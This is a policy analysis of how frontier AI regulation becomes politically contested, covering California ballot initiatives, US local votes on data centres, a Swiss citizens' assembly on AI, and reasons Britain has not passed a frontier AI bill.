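Frontier AI has come closest to a public vote in California. A proposed law there needs 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot and then a simple majority to pass. Californians have submitted 2,152 initiatives since 1911, of which 401 reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, according to Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*. About 140 initiatives have therefore passed, or 6.5% of those submitted. Gathering signatures cost an average of $15.08 per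 required signature in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. At that rate, a sponsor would need about $8.2 million to put a proposed law on the ballot.

Alexander Oldham had no such money. He had worked for his family's small boat-chartering business and had never run a campaign. On 1 December 2025 he filed two initiatives.

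The first initiative would have created a California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members with specified kinds of expertise. The commission could have licensed, audited and fined AI companies. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, a company would have had to submit a safety plan and notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities, and the commission could have limited the expansion if it found the plan inadequate. The initiative went well beyond SB 53, which requires no licence.

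The second applied to AI developers set up as nonprofits or public benefit corporations (companies with a stated social purpose). They would have needed approval from another expert commission before substantially expanding their systems' capabilities, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*.

Both measures would have asked voters to hand the decisions to experts. The public can therefore use a referendum to give experts control directly, which would partly answer the objection that nobody elected them.

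The state cleared both initiatives for signature gathering in early February 2026. Oldham withdrew them by the end of the month, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". OpenAI had looked into his background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and that his mother knew an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. According to the local news site SFist, OpenAI then asked California's campaign finance watchdog to investigate. Oldham said that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years, and that he had written the proposals himself with help from chatbots. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them.

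OpenAI's pressure may well have ended the campaign, but it probably did not prevent a vote. Oldham told Politico he never meant to run a serious campaign and only wanted to raise awareness. Without millions of dollars or a large volunteer organisation, he would almost certainly have failed to collect enough signatures. His withdrawal is therefore no evidence of what Californians think about licensing AI companies.

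In October 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that would have barred minors from using certain chatbots and set damages for harm. OpenAI filed a rival measure in December that largely repeated existing law, according to the news site CalMatters (2026). Each measure contained a clause that would have cancelled the other if the other received fewer votes.

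The two sponsors merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. The joint version would have required companies to check users' ages and prohibited advertising aimed at children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). It also included independent safety audits. A month later OpenAI decided not to go ahead, which the children's group Fairplay (2026) welcomed. Critics still wanted the measure withdrawn completely. In March, EPIC (2026) and other groups complained that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides should not write its own rules.

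The legislature then passed its own bill on the subject. On 10 September, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits and yearly risk assessments for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

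The prospect of a vote may have helped produce this law. California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election so they can settle for a compromise in the legislature. But legislators had other strong reasons to act, including the death of Adam Raine, the teenager they named the law after, whose parents had sued OpenAI.

Newsom had signed laws on overseeing AI companies the day before, with Anthropic's support. One requires the state to write rules for independent evaluators, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot* (2026). No similar initiative was heading for the ballot at the time, so legislators evidently did not need the threat of one to strengthen oversight.

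A successful initiative could also have made frontier rules hard to update. California's legislature cannot change a law that voters have passed without their approval, unless the law itself allows it. Common Sense Media's original measure would have let a simple majority of legislators amend it, while OpenAI's required two-thirds. Limits on amendment protect a popular law from later lobbying. But an initiative that fixed a computing threshold, against the advice of Newsom's experts, could leave the state with an outdated threshold for years. Oldham's first proposal would have reduced this risk by letting its commission write regulations.

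### Switzerland's Internet Initiative

Switzerland may vote on a measure that covers AI, though not until after 2026. The Internet Initiative would make digital platforms, search engines and AI services legally accountable if they breach their duty of care. Large platforms would need a legal representative in Switzerland and could face fines or, as a last resort, restrictions on access. According to Le News, the initiative's committee includes politicians from six parties, from the Greens to the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The committee has until 3 September 2027 to collect 100,000 signatures.

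The initiative covers generative AI, but its sponsors mainly talk about illegal images, cybercrime, disinformation and harm to children. A developer could meet those duties and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But the campaign could offer a useful comparison with Hutter's findings, because its backers come from parties that usually oppose each other. If the parties stay united through a campaign, a vote on AI could be prominent without being very polarised.

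### The votes on data centres

American voters decided dozens of ballot measures connected with AI in November 2026, but these measures were about data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*).

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
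| Approved a partial ban, often on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval of projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement against data centres | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement in favour of them | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or terms for a development | 6 |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 |

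The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), is wrong because only five of the 41 results were full bans, and nine of the measures were not binding.

Trackers disagree about the total. Redbud Consulting counted at least 45 measures, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, while Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 approved restrictions. The differences may come from borderline cases. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure only if "the question itself is about data centers", which takes some judgement when a measure covers all large developments. The trackers agree that the only exception that day was Harwood, a town of about 800 people in North Dakota.

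On 1 December, by contrast, about 65% of voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre that was already under construction. Only about 1,000 people voted. An opponent, Debra Hobbs, thought the developer's local spending, including $150,000 for the school district, had helped win approval, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). McCauley (2026) counted 47 measures up to mid-November in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Adding Clarksville's two gives 49, with 46 results in favour of limits. Hollis in Maine and Mandan in North Dakota were due to vote later in December.

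These results overstate how strongly Americans in general oppose data centres, because the places that voted were not a random sample. More than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to the news outlet Capital B, so many votes took place where opponents had already organised. In Ohio, 79% of voters in Sunbury backed a ban on large sites and 87% in Perry backed restrictions, but a statewide poll in October found that a smaller majority of Ohio adults, 55%, opposed data centres in their communities.

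Capital B reasonably described the anger at technology companies when it called the midterms a "sprawling referendum" in which the industry's demand for electricity became a test of political power. But the results were not a verdict on AI safety, because the ballot measures addressed other issues. Many limited electricity use, typically to 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Such a limit applies equally to a site that streams films and one that trains a frontier model, and it does not require anyone to test the model or report what goes wrong.

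As in the national polls, people's reasons were mostly local. Ohioans talked about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Someone who fears that AI could escape human control might still vote for a data centre because it brings tax revenue, while someone who thinks AI is harmless might vote against it because of the noise.

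A local ban also gives residents little protection from a dangerous model, because the developer can train it in another state and people in the town will probably still be able to use it. If enough places refused data centres, a shortage of computing power could slow AI development, but that would slow safe and dangerous projects alike. The effect so far is limited, since projects in Ohio that already had permits are largely going ahead.

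Harwood's measure had the most in common with a frontier AI law. It would have required an independent professional review of technical information, more public disclosure, a hearing, and written findings backed by evidence. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). But the result is poor evidence that people dislike independent audits. The mayor said the reviews would be a financial burden on a small town and could affect other businesses. The measure would not have stopped the data centre already under construction, and a councillor feared that the developer might try to remove its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue.

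### Letting a few citizens study the question

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen partly by lottery, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. It could avoid a weakness of referendums, in which most voters have little time to study what they are deciding. This is a particular problem for frontier AI because voters would have to judge unfamiliar terms such as computing thresholds and model evaluations. Klaus and colleagues note that Californians often complain that initiatives are too complicated, and that voters in doubt tend to choose "no".

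The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for all four days. The organisers then drew 40 members in a lottery weighted to make the group resemble the region's population in age, sex, education and political views.

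The 177 volunteers were 2.5% of the people invited. They were better educated than the other respondents and included fewer people on the political right. The weighted lottery corrected some of this. University graduates made up 49% of the volunteers, 44% of everyone who answered the survey and 38% of the assembly. Weighting cannot correct for differences the organisers did not measure, such as a strong interest in technology or a habit of taking part in public life. Assembly members, for instance, voted regularly and mostly had stable finances.

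On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and how much computing power and energy it needs. Two national parliamentarians, one from the Centre and one from the Greens, discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss organisation, spoke on the second day. The members then chose five issues, drafted proposals in groups and settled the final wording together, partly by voting.

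The members produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans and an independent body to audit ethical practice. None sets a rule specifically for the most capable models, although 63% of survey respondents were very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members did call in their preamble for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. The organisers had asked about AI in general, so a group with four days had little reason to concentrate on frontier developers.

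The choice of experts is a weakness. The main speaker came from the centre that organised and helped to fund the assembly, and one proposal is for lasting research funding, with EPFL among the possible recipients. This does not prove that the organisers steered the members. Respondents trusted universities far more than technology companies before the assembly met, and the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people who have heard few competing experts may not notice what those experts left out. An assembly on frontier AI would need speakers who disagree about catastrophic risk, chosen by somebody other than a developer or a research centre seeking funds.

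The members' average opinion of AI became more favourable over the four days. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the evidence, the speakers or the discussions caused the change. The change would not necessarily spread to the public, because few people have four days to spend on the subject. A referendum campaign reaches millions of voters, but gives most of them much less help in understanding the question.

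The assembly's effect on policy is also unclear. Its proposals are not binding, and the organisers describe them as a basis for further academic and political discussion. No Swiss law or government decision is known to have resulted from them. Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, one of the two politicians who addressed the members, supports the Internet Initiative, but that does not show that the assembly influenced it.

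A legislature could give an assembly more influence by asking it a narrower question and promising either to adopt its answer or to explain publicly why it had not. Members could leave model testing to experts and decide how large a risk of a mass-casualty attack would justify delaying a useful model, and who should bear the losses from the delay.

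## What drives contestation where no referendum is held?

Frontier AI became a subject of public conflict in the United States without a referendum. The argument has been quieter in Britain, although British respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred safety to innovation even more strongly than the Americans did. Researchers have several theories of how a technical subject becomes a political fight, but most of them do not easily explain Britain.

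### When power moves to a new body

The best-developed theory comes from research on the European Union. When governments transfer powers to an EU institution, people who never chose it may question its right to decide, and politicians have to defend the transfer in public. If this *authority transfer* drives conflict, debates should be fiercest when a treaty gives the EU new powers, and grow fiercer over the decades as those powers accumulate.

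In *Authority transfer or membership conflict?*, Grande and Hutter (2015) tested this on 86 debates in six countries between the early 1970s and the late 2000s, using the same politicisation index that Hutter later applied to referendums. Within EU member states, treaties that transferred power usually caused more conflict than the admission of other countries. But debates over a country's own entry scored more than 2.5 times as high as debates over treaties, and politicisation did not rise steadily over time.

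The same treaties also caused very different levels of conflict in different countries. Treaty debates averaged 0.62 on the index in France, 0.35 in Britain and 0.23 in Germany. The Maastricht Treaty committed Germany to giving up its currency, yet it caused far less conflict there than in France, where the debate had the highest score in the data.

Whether a country held a referendum explained more than half of the variation in scores. Grande and Hutter think this is because a referendum makes every party take a position, whereas a divided party can avoid the issue in an ordinary election. Without a referendum, then, a transfer of power can still be contested, but only if some politicians choose to make it an issue.

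Elections seem to make a smaller difference. In the fullest analysis, each month closer to a national election added about 0.01 to a debate's score, or roughly 0.12 over a year, compared with an average score of 0.26. The effect appeared only after the researchers controlled for other factors, and they give it little weight.

The theory concerns international bodies, but its logic could also apply to a new national regulator or to the federal government taking powers from the states. Company opposition is weak evidence for the theory, because a company that faces fines will object no matter who imposes them. Resistance to preemption from Republican state officials is better evidence, since many of them objected to losing the power itself.

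### Distrust of the technology

Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024), in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, divide the regulation of a new technology into five phases:

- *Laissez-faire*: the technology spreads and politicians pay little attention.
- *Awareness*: people discuss its effects, and officials apply existing rules to it.
- *Politicisation*: politicians decide that it poses risks that may need new rules.
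- *Regulation*: legislators write the rules, and lobbying peaks.
- *Cool-off*: authorities apply and enforce the rules.

Their third phase requires only political attention, whereas Hutter's definition also includes opposed positions. They argue that distrust helps move a technology from awareness to politicisation. In the United States in the 1920s, for example, plane crashes frightened passengers and investors so much that the aviation industry itself lobbied for federal rules.

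Their evidence on AI comes mostly from EU documents. National leaders asked the European Commission to act in October 2017, and the expert group it then set up used the word "trust" 145 times in a 41-page 2019 report. But a government that wants people to adopt a technology has reason to talk about trust whether or not people distrust it.

To show that distrust is a cause of contestation, the researchers compared AI with supermarket self-checkouts, which they believed people did not distrust. Self-checkouts spread in the same years as AI and also threatened jobs, yet the researchers found no calls for EU rules on them. However, one case is weak evidence, and the researchers infer the lack of distrust partly from growing use, even though people can use a technology more while distrusting it.

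Their final, more modest claim is that distrust leads to contestation only when another condition is present. In the cases they studied, that condition was a fear that workers would lose their jobs. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because if a distrustful country stays calm, one can always say that the other condition was missing.

### Disputed values and borrowed issues

A technology can also become political when people publicly connect it to their values. Koenig (2025) argues in *Politicising AI* that an obvious violation of shared values may cause little conflict because nobody defends it. Fake sexual images of real people are a likely example. A system with ambiguous effects leaves more room for conflict because each side can promote its own interpretation.

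Frontier AI fits this description well. The UN panel's "evidence dilemma" gives one side a reason to act early and the other a reason to wait. But the evidence is just as ambiguous in Britain as in the United States, so ambiguity cannot explain why Americans fight about AI regulation more than the British do.

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that AI enters politics through concerns people already have. When politicians notice that AI has become a big subject, they attach it to their usual message, so Bernie Sanders connects it to corporate power and Josh Hawley to the technology giants. How far this goes depends less on the actual risks of AI than on whether voters accept the connection and how angry they already are about the older issue. Leicht even expects inflation to affect the fate of AI bills more than the technology does.

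The data centre votes fit this argument, because opponents mostly gave local reasons. The Senate's 99–1 vote against preemption also fits. Leicht points out that the opposition ranged from musicians in Nashville to people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that such a coalition can stop a measure without agreeing on what to pass instead.

Leicht therefore advises supporters and opponents of regulation to settle frontier rules quietly, before public attention makes precise drafting impossible. He accepts that this delays the public's say but argues that voters can judge the results later. The advice depends on companies compromising when few people are watching, and Leicht concedes that campaigners have good reason to go public if companies won't. His examples are almost all American, so Britain is a useful test of his argument.

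### What the British want

In British Social Attitudes data reported in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), 72% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. The share was 76% among the most left-wing third of respondents and 70% among the most right-wing third, with about 1,080 people in each group.

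Personal circumstances mattered more than ideology. In an analysis of 2,979 respondents, people with basic digital skills had about 70% higher odds of choosing laws than people without them, after the researchers controlled for income, age, education and other factors. But respondents could choose any number of measures, so the 72% shows approval but is weak evidence of urgency. The survey also asked mainly about uses such as policing, cancer scans and driverless cars, which frontier rules do not cover.

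The UK AI Compass covered safety more directly. For *What the UK public thinks about AI*, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025. They oversampled ethnic minorities and closely fought constituencies, then weighted the results to match the population, which left an effective sample of 2,774. Eighty-five percent supported stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred voluntary guidelines. Although about 60% had used AI tools, 69% expressed concern, so growing use is a poor sign of trust.

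Britons also doubt that their government can do what they ask of it. In the same survey, 80% distrusted its ability to control AI.

The survey's organisers go further and claim that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". People who had left the governing Labour Party were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. The organisers say that worried voters who have given up on government tend to move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, and those who still think it can act tend to move to the Greens.

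This is only a correlation, and people who are unhappy about many things may both dislike AI and stop supporting the party in power. The regional figures do not fit the claim neatly either. Reform gained 21 points in Scotland, where 51% had no trust at all in the government on AI, but only 11 points in the East Midlands, where 64% had none.

### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising legislation for developers of the most powerful models. A draft bill was due by the end of that year, but about 20 months after the promise there was no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026).

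The UK's original, narrow plan would have required companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing. Ministers postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and to avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian-language report. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

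By then, copyright had become a separate public dispute. Elton John, Paul McCartney and other musicians opposed a plan to let developers train models on protected work unless its owner opted out. Leicht's argument fits this case well because AI became a public issue in Britain through an old dispute about artists' rights. Linking that dispute to a bill on model testing probably made the bill harder to pass.

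By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill, but Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, had introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security by disabling or getting around human authorities, and would have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" needed to build one.

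*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered the bill together with the American proposal on 8 September, the same day Jacob Coxon posted his warning, so the bill was not a response to it. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. The first main debate on Sobel's bill was due on 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further.

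ControlAI's bill was part of wider pressure inside Parliament. Members of the House of Lords proposed a last-resort power to shut down dangerous AI systems or data centres. The government rejected the proposal because it would not stop people abroad from building or misusing AI. Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI bill. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to examine models, require incident reports or stop a release. The report came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members.

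This pressure crosses party lines. Conservative and Labour governments have both promised to give the AI Security Institute a basis in law, and neither has done so, so neither party can easily attack the other over it. Reform and the Greens have gained many voters who worry about AI, but that does not show what either party would legislate. The Compass survey found one argument that appealed to supporters of both parties, which was that regulation would rein in billionaires. In Hutter's terms, Britain has had a lot of actor expansion but little polarisation between parties.

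Ministers have given several reasons for waiting to legislate. In the autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. Breese quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that the copyright claim overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer, but training without a licence is unlikely to be a crime.

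On 12 October Narayan, the UK's AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Ministers can point to the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests as a reason to wait before legislating. Narayan said that binding rules could follow if those arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But the institute also gives people who want a law evidence to use against the government.

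LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from the institute on 30 November. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham chose the passages, but he had asked the institute to publish the letter, so critics could check the context.

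Burnham responded with a new Cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions £500 million for testing and cyber defence and a cybersecurity bill, but no bill on frontier developers. Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach may not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

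### Why the American argument is louder

The electoral calendar explains some of the difference. As the midterms approached, possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans, the Los Angeles Times reported in September. Britain last held a general election in July 2024 and need not hold another until 2029. But the American argument was under way more than a year before the midterms. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws in July 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

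Campaign money also arrived after the argument had begun. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote and 11 months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The super PACs then helped make AI an election issue, which is harder in Britain because the law limits campaign spending by parties and candidates.

Local costs explain the votes on data centres better than they explain the fight over frontier rules. Opponents of SB 1047 objected to its liability and shutdown requirements and argued that it would harm innovation. These complaints are unrelated to the water or electricity bills of people living near a data centre.

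Labour appears to have an electoral incentive to pass a British AI law, since it is losing voters in two directions and nearly everyone in the Compass survey wanted stronger rules. But the survey did not show that those voters would return to Labour over AI, while antagonizing Washington or deterring investors could do immediate harm.

The two systems also give legislators different opportunities. An American state legislature can pass a frontier AI law against the president's wishes, and then Congress and the White House have to respond. In Britain the government controls most of Parliament's timetable, so ministers can avoid much of the fight by not introducing a bill.

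The best-supported reason for Britain's missing bill is that the companies are American, because the wish to stay in line with Washington reportedly caused the first postponement. Britain also risks losing access to frontier models for testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* notes that the Trump administration had already shown it could block foreign testers' access. However, the companies' location does not by itself prevent regulation, since the EU regulates the same companies. The EU has a larger market, which companies would find harder to abandon, and it had agreed on its Act before Trump returned to office.

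Britain's dependence on American companies and the government's control of Parliament are probably the main reasons there is no AI bill. Without a bill, no power is about to change hands, so companies and parties have less to fight over.

### The explanations compared

The table records whether each factor was present in disputes over frontier rules. "Unclear" means that the evidence does not settle the point.

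| | California | US federal government | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open conflict** | High over SB 1047, lower over SB 53 | High | Moderate, mostly among companies, campaigners and legislators | Limited, mostly inside Parliament |
| Power moving to a new body | Yes under SB 1047, little under SB 53 | Yes, from the states to Washington | Yes, to the AI Office | No |
| Public distrust of AI | Partly: 48% worried, 38% hopeful | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
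| Disputed values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attachment to older issues | Unclear | Yes: child safety, corporate power | Yes: competitiveness, copyright | Yes: copyright |
| National election close | In 2024, not in 2025 | In 2026, not in 2025 | Unclear | No |
| Campaign money | No super PAC campaign yet in 2024 | Yes, from August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Local costs | Unclear | Yes, but over data centres | Unclear | Unclear |
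| Parties gain by taking sides | Unclear: Democrats disagreed with each other | Partly: both parties are split | Unclear | Little so far |
| Leading developers based there | Yes | Yes | Few | Few |

Disputed values are present in all four cases, so the comparison cannot show whether they make a difference. Distrust is almost as common. Britain shows that distrust is not enough to produce a law or a fight between parties, but it might still be necessary for conflict.

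At the federal level in 2026, nearly all the possible drivers of contestation were present at once: an election was approaching, super PACs were spending, the companies were American, and Congress was considering taking powers from the states. Comparing these four cases therefore cannot show how much each driver contributed.

Of the possible explanations, the amount of power a proposal transfers matches the level of conflict most closely. It also distinguishes the EU from Britain, even though both have few leading developers of their own. But ministers in Britain may have avoided giving anyone new powers because they expected a fight, in which case the expected conflict limited the transfer of power. In California, the bill that transferred less power also cost companies less, so cost could explain the difference in conflict instead.

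A British government bill giving the AI Security Institute legal powers could distinguish between some of these causes if it were introduced well before the next election. If parties and campaigners divided over it, neither an approaching election nor super PAC money could be the reason. If it passed as quietly as Illinois's law did, the transfer of power would look much less important as a cause.
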